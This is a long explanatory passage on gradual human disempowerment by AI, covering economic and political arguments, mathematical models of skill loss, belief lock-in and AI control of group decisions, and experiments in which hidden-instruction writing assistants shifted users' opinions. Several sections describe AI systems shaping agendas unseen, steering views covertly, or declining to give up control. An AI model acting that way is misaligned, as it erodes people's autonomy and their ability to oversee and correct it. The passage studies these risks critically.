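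States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud says. He repeats the political scientist Allan Dafoe's explanation that Prussia's reluctant elite began to educate the population in the 1700s because armies of musketeers, which needed educated recruits, were beating knights and poorly armed peasants. Duvenaud fears that this process could run in reverse if states no longer need their people.

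But being needed has not always made people free. Plantation owners needed slaves and used violence to make them work. A ruler's need for labour explains why he keeps people alive, but it explains their freedom only where they are more useful to him free than coerced. Duvenaud makes this narrower claim about the West. He thinks states there have allowed freedom and private property for two or three centuries because doing so produced the most growth.

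Governments also treat some people well whom the economy hardly needs. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but have considerable political power. But they are a minority, many have working children, and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. We can therefore infer little from their position about a society in which almost nobody works.

### How the pressure spreads

Competition would make institutions replace people even when their leaders would rather not. A company that has employees check every decision is slower and more expensive than a rival that lets AI decide, so it loses customers. Duvenaud expects a hospital that still uses human surgeons to look reckless once machines operate more safely than they do. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues add that firms and students may stop investing in a skill as soon as they expect AI to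 take it over, which makes people easier to replace.

The paper argues that using one institution to keep another in check, such as having a government protect people from what happens in the economy, often moves the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income, it makes up for the lost wages, but people who used to fund the state now depend on it. If it regulates AI-made films and news to protect people from manipulation, officials gain control over what people see.

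Those with power in one area can also use it to gain power in another. For decades, tobacco companies used their profits to influence politicians and public attitudes to smoking, and AI companies have similar reasons to resist regulation. People who have lost their economic influence would therefore find it harder to defend their political influence.

### One citizen in a state that lives on AI profits

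An invented example shows how people could lose most of their bargaining power even if the law on strikes stayed the same. A government collects $100 billion a year, $70 billion of it from wages and from what wage-earners buy, so a one-week general strike costs the treasury about $1.35 billion. Then AI replaces most workers. The government still collects $100 billion, but $95 billion of it now comes from the profits of AI companies, and the same strike costs less than $0.1 billion.

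A lorry driver who loses her job to self-driving lorries may come to depend on a basic income. When she was working, she could refuse an employer's terms and look for another job. If the government makes location tracking a condition of the basic income, refusing would leave her without an income. Even a government that never attached such a condition would dominate her in Philip Pettit's sense, because it could attach one at will, unless she had a right to the payment that a court would enforce.

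Protest also becomes harder. In 2022, Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement drove to the capital and honked there for weeks. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that in future nobody will have a big truck to protest with. Drivers could still march, but governments would no longer have to avoid giving orders that human police and soldiers would refuse, because automated forces would obey them. Duvenaud thinks governments would also have more reason to restrict protest, because people without jobs would have time for it and each group would want a larger share of the basic income.

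Her freedom to move may also have depended on her work. Duvenaud believes that Canada ended its COVID-19 lockdowns earlier than public health officials wanted because the economy needed people to go out. He also mentions that the province of New Brunswick banned walks in the woods in 2025 because of fire risk but let industrial work there continue. These examples are only suggestive, since governments also ended lockdowns because voters were tired of them. Emigrating would probably become harder too, because other countries would be admitting a dependant instead of a worker.

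The driver may be materially better off than before. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for cases where people live comfortably but have little say. They distinguish it from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to afford necessities such as food and land because AI companies can outbid them.

The paper's main historical evidence is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil revenue and therefore depends less on its citizens. Duvenaud contrasts Saudi Arabia, where people who cause trouble at the top can lose their comfortable posts, with Norway, where a democratic government shared the wealth. But Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when it found oil, and Norway was already a democracy. Two countries are weak evidence, but oil money seems to have helped preserve the existing form of government in both. That is fairly good news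 for people in democracies, though not conclusive, because most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, so their government has never stopped needing them.

### Seeing the change and failing to stop it

The travellers who lost their railway in Ithaca had no reason to think that a single car journey endangered it. Gradual disempowerment, as the argument describes it, is different because everybody might understand the danger and still contribute to it.

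Suppose two rival countries can each leave budget decisions to elected people or hand them to AI. If both keep people in charge, each country values the result at 10. If both hand the decisions to AI, each gets 6. If only one does, it pulls ahead and gets 12, while the other gets 3. Each government does better by using AI no matter what the other does, because it gets 12 instead of 10 if the other keeps people in charge, and 6 instead of 3 if the other uses AI. Both end up with 6 instead of 10, even though both could see this from the start.

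Duvenaud compares this to the approach of a world war, which many people may see coming and make more likely by trying to prevent it. He also gives the example of companies, which become more bureaucratic as they age even though everyone in them knows that this happens. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs from AI and then find that they can't slow automation without falling behind. Voters would be fully aware of the problem but would keep electing people who could not solve it.

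Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that good advice from AI systems is the biggest reason for hope. An honest assistant could warn people early and suggest ways to cooperate. But he doubts that governments would let citizens have assistants that were entirely loyal to their users. Most people agree that an AI system should not help anyone build a bomb, but a government might also ban it from helping to organise an effective protest.

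Kulveit and colleagues also think that many people might not notice the shift in power, because growth, low crime and efficient public services could hide it. Their argument doesn't depend on this, but whether people notice affects which preparation would help. Measuring people's influence, which the paper also proposes, would help a society that had not noticed its loss, while one that had noticed but was caught in a race would need agreements it could enforce.

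Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could help people stage coups, is more optimistic about such agreements. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that they deal with one another repeatedly. In the example above, a country that breaks an agreement gains 2 in the first year but loses 4 in every later year if its rival then hands over as well, so it does better by keeping the agreement. This works only if each side can detect cheating and if a rival that falls a year behind can still catch up.

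### Owners, voters and courts

Davidson's main objection is that people would still own things. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they earn wages, governments can tax those wages. People with money would also remain the main customers for films, books and news, so companies would keep making what those people like. He concludes that the most likely outcomes are that a few people end up with most of the power, or that AI systems pursue aims of their own. He guesses that it is about a tenth as likely that everyone loses power even though AI systems reliably do what their owners want.

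Millidge (2025), in *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, notes that landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. The new wealth came from factories and railways instead of farmland, and much of it went to new firms that no landowner could have picked in advance. Some readers replied that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average, and others answered that this overlooks the families who lost everything. These claims are compatible, since a family can stay rich while losing political control.

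Ownership offers even less protection to people who own little. Duvenaud observed in 2025 that an ordinary person who expected AI to succeed could not directly buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, because both were private companies. The lorry driver has no factory and perhaps no savings. If Davidson is right, a human still holds power over her, which matters a great deal for the future of humanity but much less for whether she can refuse, protest or bargain.

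Other critics have asked which safeguard would have to fail. In online discussion of the paper, one named three conditions that hold today and might continue to hold: people can stop AI systems from seriously deceiving them, they do not give AI systems strong property rights before they trust their values, and no global war seems worth starting. As long as all three hold, the critic argued, owners and politicians can see a bad outcome coming and change what their AI systems do. The critic accepted that any of these conditions would be hard to restore once lost.

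A defender of the thesis answered by imagining a contest between two teams of people and AI systems, in which only the more powerful team survives the week. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible, while the other adds the condition that its people must stay in charge. The defender expected the first team to win and its people to lose control. The critics replied that a loyal AI system could compete just as hard and let its owners decide later what to do with the winnings, since keeping a few people alive and in charge takes few resources. That seems right if obeying people doesn't slow the system down, but having people approve decisions along the way would put the second team at a serious disadvantage.

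Voters and courts would also keep their formal powers. A parliament could guarantee a basic income by law, and judges could order a government to pay it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that politicians may come to rely on AI systems to draft and interpret laws, and that citizens may eventually be unable to use the legal system without AI help. Davidson sees little harm in this if everyone has an AI system that represents their interests. He also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond. Whether they can respond depends on timing, because strikes and elections are most effective while the government still needs the people taking part.

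### Whether a peaceful decline would be bad

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, questions whether losing influence is bad for people. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he wrote that groups often lose relative power as economies grow. The aristocracy lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. If the economy grew a hundredfold and humans' share fell to 5 per cent, people would still be five times richer than before.

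Barnett expects people to live on property, investments and public support, as retired people do now. He adds that AI systems may deserve moral consideration, in which case it could be good for them to pursue their own goals, as children do when they grow up. His argument applies only if the change is peaceful and lawful.

One critic asked what "lawfully" could mean once AI systems were far more powerful than people. Barnett answered that every individual is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people live safely because the law protects them. The reply was that chimpanzees could never have set up a law to keep humans out of their habitat. Barnett's comparison is also weak because the people who enforce today's laws need the same protection. AI systems might have reason to keep laws that protected them from one another without extending those laws to humans.

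The comparison with aristocrats also supports Barnett's case better in Britain than in France or Russia, where revolutions took nobles' property and often their lives. And a ruined aristocrat could look for a job, which people could not do in the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Barnett is right that losing influence is not the same as losing freedom. Someone with a secure income and few restrictions might have more options than a lorry driver has today, and would then be freer by the standard of non-interference. Their freedom by the standard of non-domination would depend on whether people could still contest and control the power that protected them. Duvenaud's answer to people who welcome a handover is that things might turn out well by luck, but people should keep control so they can choose the outcome.

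### Resistance and conflict

The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would lose power so quietly. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that scenarios in which people lose power gradually include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out the social mechanisms by which people resist. He thinks these scenarios treat technology as the main cause of events and people largely as onlookers.

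Jedlička describes one mechanism that works through expectations. If customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and may cause the failure they feared. Fear of AI could similarly change its development before the technology reaches any particular level. He calls a sudden break of this kind a "social singularity". People who believed that AI was about to take away their influence might prevent the loss they expected by organising and electing different governments.

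He also cites the psychological theory of reactance, according to which people are motivated to restore a freedom they value when they feel it is threatened. His historical cases are the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were.

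These cases are evidence that people can notice what they are losing, as the Luddites did, but they are weaker evidence that resistance succeeds. Jedlička accepts that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, that current protests are too small to stop AI, and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could unfold for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

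The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, another of his examples, won limits on the use of AI. The studios still needed writers, so the result fits his theory and that of Kulveit and colleagues equally well. It suggests that people can protect themselves while others depend on their work, but it can't show what they could do once others no longer do.

Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stronger traditions of employment protection and market regulation than the United States, so it might absorb job losses with less conflict. Kulveit and colleagues see a risk that countries that give up some of AI's benefits to protect their citizens could fall behind countries that do not. Neither paper settles the empirical question of how far behind they would fall.

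The argument that people lose influence when they are no longer needed therefore gives good reason to expect pressure on their freedom if AI replaces most of their work, but no estimate of how strong that pressure would be. Informed guesses differ enormously. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who put at 50 per cent the chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Davidson finds only far lower probabilities plausible. Formal models, including one from the research organisation RAND, can make the assumptions behind such guesses explicit.

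The speed of the change could matter as much as its strength. If wages lost their importance over forty years, voters in a country with elections every four years would have about ten chances to secure their rights while the government still depended on their taxes. If the change took five years, they would have one or two.

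## Mathematical models of sudden or permanent loss

Small causes can have large effects. If someone leans a little in a canoe and sits up again, the canoe steadies itself, but past a certain point one more inch of leaning turns it over. Mathematicians call the upright position a stable state because the canoe returns to it after a small push. Upside down is a second stable state, so moving back an inch will not undo the capsize. If reliance on AI worked like this, decades of steps that looked harmless could be followed by a loss of freedom too fast for elections or courts to deal with.

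Researchers have recently built mathematical models in which gradual change leads to sudden or permanent loss. The three covered in most detail here are about people's ability to do things without AI, the independence of their beliefs, and their say in group decisions.

### Skill and delegation

Park, Kim and Han modelled what happens to people's ability at a task as they delegate more of it to AI, in *The enrichment paradox* (2026). They write ability as H, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and the share of the work that people delegate as D, which also runs from 0 to 1. Ability then changes over time according to

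dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD.

The first part is learning, at a rate a. People learn only from the share of the work they still do themselves, 1 − D. The term H + e makes learning faster for people who already know something, and the small number e, set at 0.01, lets a complete beginner learn slowly. The term 1 − H slows learning as people approach full competence. The second part is forgetting, at a rate b. People forget faster when they delegate more and when they have more ability to lose.

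Suppose people want to keep their ability at 0.9. If they delegate a fifth of the work, learning is 0.073a and forgetting is 0.18b, so the learning rate a must be about 2.5 times the forgetting rate b for the two to balance. If they delegate four-fifths, a must be about 40 times b. The required ratio is sixteen times higher because they get a quarter of the practice and forget four times as fast.

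In their simulations, Park and colleagues set a at 0.05 and b at 0.03, a ratio of only 1.7. With these values, the equation implies that people who always delegated a fifth of their work would settle at an ability of about 0.85, those who delegated half at about 0.41, and those who delegated four-fifths at less than 0.01.

People don't keep delegation fixed, however, so the model has a second equation:

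dD/dt = D(1 − D)[g(K − H) + sD].

Here K is the capability of the AI system on the same scale as H, g is how strongly people respond to the difference between K and H, and s is social pressure. People delegate more when the system is better than they are and when others are delegating too. Delegation lowers their ability, which makes the AI system look better by comparison and leads to more delegation.

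Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps, with some random variation. The people began with an average ability of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their work. When K was below 0.80, average ability stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, 0.162 when K was 0.90, and 0.045 when K was 0.95, so a modest improvement in the AI system eliminated most of what people could do without it.

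They also modelled rules that made people do some of the work unaided. With K at 0.90, reserving 20 per cent of tasks for unaided work raised final ability from 0.159 to 0.305. The abstract correctly describes this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but the people still lost more than 60 per cent of what they started with. Only a rule of 40 per cent brought them above 0.5, which the paper calls a resilience threshold. Frequent breakdowns of the AI system also helped, because they too forced people to practise. When the system was unavailable a quarter of the time, final ability was 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it never failed.

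Park and colleagues added a second skill to their model to test whether people could use the time AI saves them to get better at something else. Total ability rose slightly if people put all the saved time into a skill that AI could not yet match, but both skills collapsed once AI was good at both.

### Evidence for a collapse

The simulated threshold is about 0.85, although the equations have a stable state of full ability at every K below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to random variation, which pushes some people over the boundary between the two stable states. With K at 0.90 and the same rates, the equations return people to full ability if they begin with an ability of 0.95 and delegate 2 per cent of their work. The threshold therefore depends on how skilled and how reliant people already are, so a regulator could not determine it from an AI system's test scores.

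Once K reaches 1, the system is always at least as good as any person, so complete dependence is the only stable state left. This result assumes that people hand over whatever a machine does better. But people still study and play chess, even though programs have been stronger than every human player for years. The assumption is more plausible for tasks few people enjoy, such as filling in tax forms.

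The data that Park and colleagues use cannot distinguish a collapse from an ordinary decline. They estimated the forgetting rate in school mathematics, colonoscopy, navigation and flying by taking one decline over one period in each area and calculating the rate that would produce it. A straight line or a gentle curve would fit a single measurement equally well, and they acknowledge that these fits do not test the model. Some of the inputs are also rough. For flying, 38 per cent of pilots failed certain simulator tasks, and the researchers treated this as if the average pilot had lost 38 per cent of their ability.

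Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They fitted the model to 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model has only three adjustable numbers and accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation. But D in this test is the share of each country's population that used the internet, from 2 per cent in Indonesia in 2003 to 97 per cent in Sweden in 2022. The fit is evidence that scores tended to fall where more people were online. It provides almost no evidence about AI, since the data end before most pupils could use a chatbot.

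The 2025 round of PISA does cover the chatbot years. *International launch of PISA 2025* (Cormann, 2026) reports that average mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025. They had fallen by 15 points between 2018 and 2022, so the yearly decline slowed slightly. Reading fell by 14 points, its largest drop between two rounds so far, while science held steady. These results are worrying, but a loss of 9 points from an average of 472 is about 2 per cent, far smaller than the collapse in the simulation.

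Pupils who said they had not used AI to draft their written assignments did better than those who said they had, according to the OECD (2026). But weaker pupils may have been more likely to ask AI for a draft. Cormann pointed out that many countries' results were falling well before 2020, and he linked the decline in reading to screen time and less reading for pleasure.

The model's prediction about existing AI systems should be easier to check. Park and colleagues estimated K by dividing AI systems' scores on four tests of knowledge, coding, medicine and law by those of human experts. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57. GPT-4, released in March 2023, averaged 0.86, which put it over the threshold, and GPT-4.1 had reached 0.96 by April 2025. If the model is right, people who have relied heavily on such systems since GPT-4's release should be losing their unaided ability quickly.

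The speed of the collapse is unclear because the simulation's 200 steps have no calendar length. The simulation uses a forgetting rate of 0.03 a step, which can be roughly converted to time using the estimated rates for real skills. At the rate for colonoscopy, 0.02 a week, one step would last about a week and a half, and the 200 steps would end in about 2029. At the rate for pilots, 0.002 a month, the same collapse would take 250 years. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis that long-term studies still have to test, and such studies would need a date by which the loss should have appeared.

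### Forgetting and relearning

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park and colleagues claim that the loss would be close to permanent. They write that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They attribute this to the term H + e in the learning equation. If e were zero, people with no ability could never learn anything, and with e at 0.01 they begin very slowly.

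The equation doesn't support a recovery time of centuries. At the simulation's rates, people who delegated everything would fall from an ability of 0.8 to 0.045 in about 96 steps. If they then stopped using AI altogether, they would return to 0.8 in about 84 steps, slightly faster than they declined. The paper is also inconsistent about how long recovery takes. It gives about 2,000 steps for a rise from 0 to 0.5 in one place and a recovery time of about 78 in another. Solving the equation for the rise from 0 to 0.5 gives about 92 steps.

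The assumption behind the claim is doubtful for individuals. Every child starts unable to read, and most learn within a few years because other people teach them. The assumption is more reasonable for a whole society that has lost its last teachers of a craft and never wrote the craft down. Park and colleagues have something like this in mind when they recommend keeping up training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships.

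In the model, the delegation persists. People with almost no ability have a strong reason to keep delegating to an AI system that is far better than they are. To recover their ability, they would have to do the work badly for 84 steps while a better result was immediately available. A person might do that for a skill they cared about, but a company whose competitors kept using AI probably would not, unless a regulator required all of them to do it.

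### The lock-in hypothesis

People could lose some of their independence of judgement without losing any skills. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how users and a chatbot could make each other increasingly certain of something false. Developers train chatbots partly on what people write and which answers they prefer. Users then mistake the chatbot's answer for an outside opinion, although it partly repeats their own.

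In the mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the average rent in their city. Each person keeps collecting imperfect information and tells a chatbot what they believe. The chatbot combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. People mistakenly treat this report as new evidence, and the chatbot then mistakenly treats their revised beliefs as new evidence too.

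Whether the error dies out depends on the quantity

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2,

where N − 1 is the number of people, λ1 is the weight the chatbot gives to each person's belief, and λ2 is the weight each person gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. If the result is no more than 1, everybody eventually reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, they are certain to settle on a false answer, and they become more confident in it all the time.

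With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the result is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4. Each trip through the chatbot and back then makes old evidence count four times as much, while new information accumulates only at a steady pace. Chance errors in the first few reports soon outweigh everything people learn later. With both weights at 0.05, the result is 0.25, and the early errors fade.

For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, and for a million users the weights could be a hundred times smaller. Lock-in seems almost inevitable here only because the chatbot in the model adds up everyone's confidence. If it took an average instead, giving each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the result would equal λ2, and lock-in would occur only if people trusted the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to discount the views of large groups. They also mention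 fact-checking, and AI systems that learn from sources other than their users, as forces against lock-in. In the basic model, nobody ever realises that the chatbot is repeating what users told it, and the permanence of the false belief depends on this.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The same model played an authority that saw and summarised all their opinions. One topic was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. The simulated people started out divided, averaging near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, but after 200 rounds nearly all were around 0.9. Opinions on the other three topics also converged near one end of the scale or the other.

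This is weak evidence about human beings. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and gave them no friends, newspapers or personal experience that might have changed their minds. Language models also tend to go along with what their instructions suggest. The simulation does add to the equations by showing that opinions can converge when they are expressed in ordinary language as well as in numbers.

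For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models over a year through a website other than OpenAI's. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. Diversity is close to 1 if two concepts picked at random usually sit on distant branches, and 0 if all the concepts are identical. The main analysis covered concepts connected with morality, politics or religion.

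If the feedback loop were real, diversity should decline over time, and the decline should speed up when OpenAI replaced a model with a version trained on newer human data. Results for the first prediction were mixed, since diversity in these value-laden concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The second prediction had more support. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after all three version changes in the data, although most of the other measures gave no clear result for the third.

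Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1 per cent of users, to check that the change was not just due to different people arriving. All six versions of this analysis linked new models to lower diversity, but only two of the six results were statistically significant, and both used measures the researchers considered secondary. They are not certain why the drops occur. A new version might, for instance, be better at a few popular tasks and attract more requests for those.

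What people type to a chatbot is also an incomplete record of what they believe. Someone who uses one only for work emails will mention few moral ideas to it, even if they discuss many elsewhere. The narrower range of topics in WildChat would be evidence of lost autonomy only if it reflected a narrower range of beliefs, and if people held those beliefs because the chatbot had repeated them. Experiments that randomly varied the chatbot answers people received could test this, and Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension for running them.

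### Who can decide

Skills and beliefs belong to individuals, but many of a person's options depend on group decisions. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a RAND study, models such groups using social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. Its central idea is the decisive coalition, a set of members who can settle a matter if they agree, whatever the others want. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive if any member left.

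On a small council committee, for example, Ana, Ben and Chloe decide by majority how residents may apply for housing help. Any two of them can decide, so there are three minimal decisive coalitions, each with two people. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who or what belongs to them. They identify three ways AI could change these properties.

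AI can replace human decision-makers. If the council decides that software makes Ben's and Chloe's work unnecessary and leaves Ana to sign the forms, the only minimal coalition left is Ana alone.

AI systems can also join the group. Suppose the council gives Chloe's seat to an AI system. There are still three minimal coalitions of two members each, so their number and size don't reflect the change, but only the coalition of Ana and Ben is now entirely human. Whenever Ana and Ben disagree, the AI system decides. If the council then gives Ben's seat to a second copy of the same system, and the copies always vote alike, they decide every vote regardless of how Ana votes.

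Moon and Boudreaux call the third way agenda control, which means shaping the options that decision-makers see without making the decision. The committee might have only human members but rely on an AI system to prepare its papers. If the system leaves out the option of a staffed counter, any two members can still choose freely between a phone line and an app, but no majority can choose the counter. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest of the three, since people would not know about the missing options.

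An AI system could have a similar influence without leaving anything out, simply by choosing the order of the votes. Suppose the members rank the three options like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Counter | Phone line | App |
| Ben | Phone line | App | Counter |
| Chloe | App | Counter | Phone line |

Suppose a committee must choose whether residents will use a counter, a phone line or an app to reach a service. One majority prefers the counter to the phone line, another prefers the phone line to the app, and a third majority prefers the app to the counter. If the committee first votes between the counter and the phone line, the counter wins and then loses to the app. If it first votes between the phone line and the app, the phone line wins and then loses to the counter. So long as everyone votes for what they prefer, whoever sets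 the order determines the result. A resident who can't use an app may therefore lose the counter because of the order of the votes, even though the members have real votes and hear about every option.

Human officials have always had this power, and committees have ways of limiting it, such as letting any member add an item or demand another vote. AI could make the problem worse if the same system prepared papers for thousands of committees, because one bias would affect them all. AI could also help, because Ana could ask a different system what the papers had left out, which is far cheaper than hiring an adviser.

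The model's final stage is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. The two copies of the AI system form such a coalition, but so does Ana when she signs the forms alone, and so would any human dictator. The number of coalitions measures how concentrated power is, but whether people hold that power depends on who the members are. A town with one all-powerful mayor would have as low a count as a town run by software, and its residents might be no freer.

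The mathematics does not make this final stage permanent either. A council could in principle vote to take its seats back the following week. Boudreaux gives RAND practical reasons why this might not happen. The AI systems would have to agree to give up control, people might no longer have the expertise to do the work, and removing systems from many connected decisions would be expensive. Each of these is an empirical claim that needs its own evidence. In June 2026, he and his colleagues were still developing audits of how new AI models affect human decision-making, which could supply some of this evidence.

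### Why some models have tipping points

Whether a model ends in a sudden loss can depend on a single assumption about how people behave. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, show this with a model of skill much like the one by Park and colleagues. They first suppose that a person always delegates the same share of the work, p. Skill then settles at

(1 − p) / (1 − p + cp),

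where c is the strength of forgetting relative to learning. If c is 2, somebody who delegates a fifth of the work ends with a skill of 0.67, somebody who delegates half ends with 0.33, and somebody who delegates four-fifths ends with 0.11. Skill declines smoothly as delegation rises, with no tipping point. Anyone who has some skill left and goes back to delegating less will recover to the higher level.

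When people in the model can adjust how much they delegate, they delegate more whenever the AI system's work is better than their own and less whenever it is worse. There are then two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with complete delegation. With c at 2 and an AI system whose skill is 0.5, two students who both start with a skill of 0.5 will end at opposite extremes if one begins by delegating 30 per cent of the work and the other 36 per cent. A better AI system makes complete loss of skill more likely, because it can then happen to people who start with more skill or less reliance.

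The same model gives a reason why people might not notice the loss. A student's results can improve as soon as AI does part of the work, even while the student's own skill is falling. In the long run, someone who delegates everything does exactly as well as the AI system. Poor results will eventually reveal the loss if the system is mediocre, but if it is excellent, only a test without AI would show that the student can no longer do the work. Huang and Vishnoi say they intend the model to describe general patterns and have not calibrated it to human behaviour.

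Models of shared knowledge have similar tipping points. A summary from MIT describes one in which accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn on their own. Because people rely on what others have learned, the shared stock of knowledge shrinks, and below a critical level it may not recover. In this model, moderately accurate AI leaves people better off on balance, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. In the model in *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), heavy enough use of AI eliminates the high-ability state. With somewhat lighter use, that state still exists, but people who fall below a minimum ability drift away from it.

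*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the knowledge-collapse argument, sets out two conditions for such a tipping point. People must sharply reduce their own efforts as AI becomes more accurate, and the quality of their decisions must depend heavily on shared knowledge. Under weaker assumptions, better AI still reduces shared knowledge, but gradually.

These models show that steady improvement in AI could lead to an abrupt loss of ability, even if nobody makes a large or foolish decision. They can't show that it will, because the same equations produce a gradual decline if people stop delating more work at some point. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would need the same long-term tests of individuals that would check the threshold Margondai and colleagues predict, plus a record of whether people whose ability declined went on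 to delegate more.

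## What controlled experiments show

Researchers can test some of the assumptions in these models directly. They randomly choose which people get an AI system and which don't, then compare the two groups. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be luck is probably an effect of the AI.

Many such experiments report the size of an effect as Cohen's d. This is the gap between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. The average member of the higher-scoring group would rank at about the 58th percentile of the other group if d is 0.2, and at about the 79th if d is 0.8.

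### Opinions

People who let AI finish their sentences might also adopt its opinions. Earlier studies had found that a biased writing assistant could affect reviews of films and restaurants. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant that suggested the next words whenever they paused. The assistant used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with hidden instructions. Half of these people got a version told to argue that social media was good, and the other half got one told to argue that it was bad.

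People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media was good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. The writers' own opinions also moved: in a survey after the task, 35 per cent of those who wrote alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who used the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). The whole task took about six minutes on average.

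Laziness explains only part of this shift. The views expressed by the fastest writers shifted the most, but people who spent four to six minutes on their text also expressed clearly different views from people who wrote alone. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant.

Few of the writers noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10 per cent of those it agreed with denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30 per cent of those it disagreed with. This question is imperfect, because someone could find the suggestions reasonable while seeing that they all leaned one way. But in answer to a second question, only about a third of the writers who agreed with the assistant, and a fifth of those who disagreed with it, said they thought it had influenced their argument.

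Jakesch and colleagues made the assistant extreme to find out how strong the effect could be. Of the complete sentences it suggested, 86 per cent supported its assigned side. Most commercial assistants are presumably less one-sided, but people use them for far longer than the study's six minutes. The researchers also asked people about their earlier views only at the end, when the assistant had already slightly altered their answers.

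Several of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total and a wider range of issues. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) again found that participants' attitudes moved towards the AI's position and that most participants were unaware of the bias. *Science Advances* published the final version in March 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the effect appeared among people of all political leanings, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent it.

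Williams-Ceci and colleagues also gave some people ready-made arguments to read, and these had less effect than the assistant's suggestions did. This is evidence against the view that the assistant simply made good arguments, in which case changing one's mind would be no loss of autonomy. A likely explanation is that people partly infer their opinions from their own behaviour, so they come to believe what they have just helped to write.

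Nobody interfered with these writers. They could ignore every suggestion, and about a quarter of those in the first experiment did. Any harm was to authenticity, because people took on opinions from an influence they did not recognise. Newspapers and friends change people's opinions too, but a reader usually knows that a columnist has a view. The failure of the warnings is more worrying, because it suggests that labelling an assistant as possibly biased would offer little protection.

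However, people often keep their own judgement when an AI disagrees with them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people 300 times whether a group of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy. After each answer, people saw a biased AI system's answer and could change their own. They changed it 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

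These people kept their own answer about two-thirds of the time, so they seem to have trusted the AI less than themselves. This is some evidence against the lock-in hypothesis of Qiu and colleagues, though people may trust themselves less on questions they can't settle by looking at a face. An AI's influence can also continue after people stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased system on a simulated medical diagnosis went on to make the same kind of error without it.

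### Wrong suggestions

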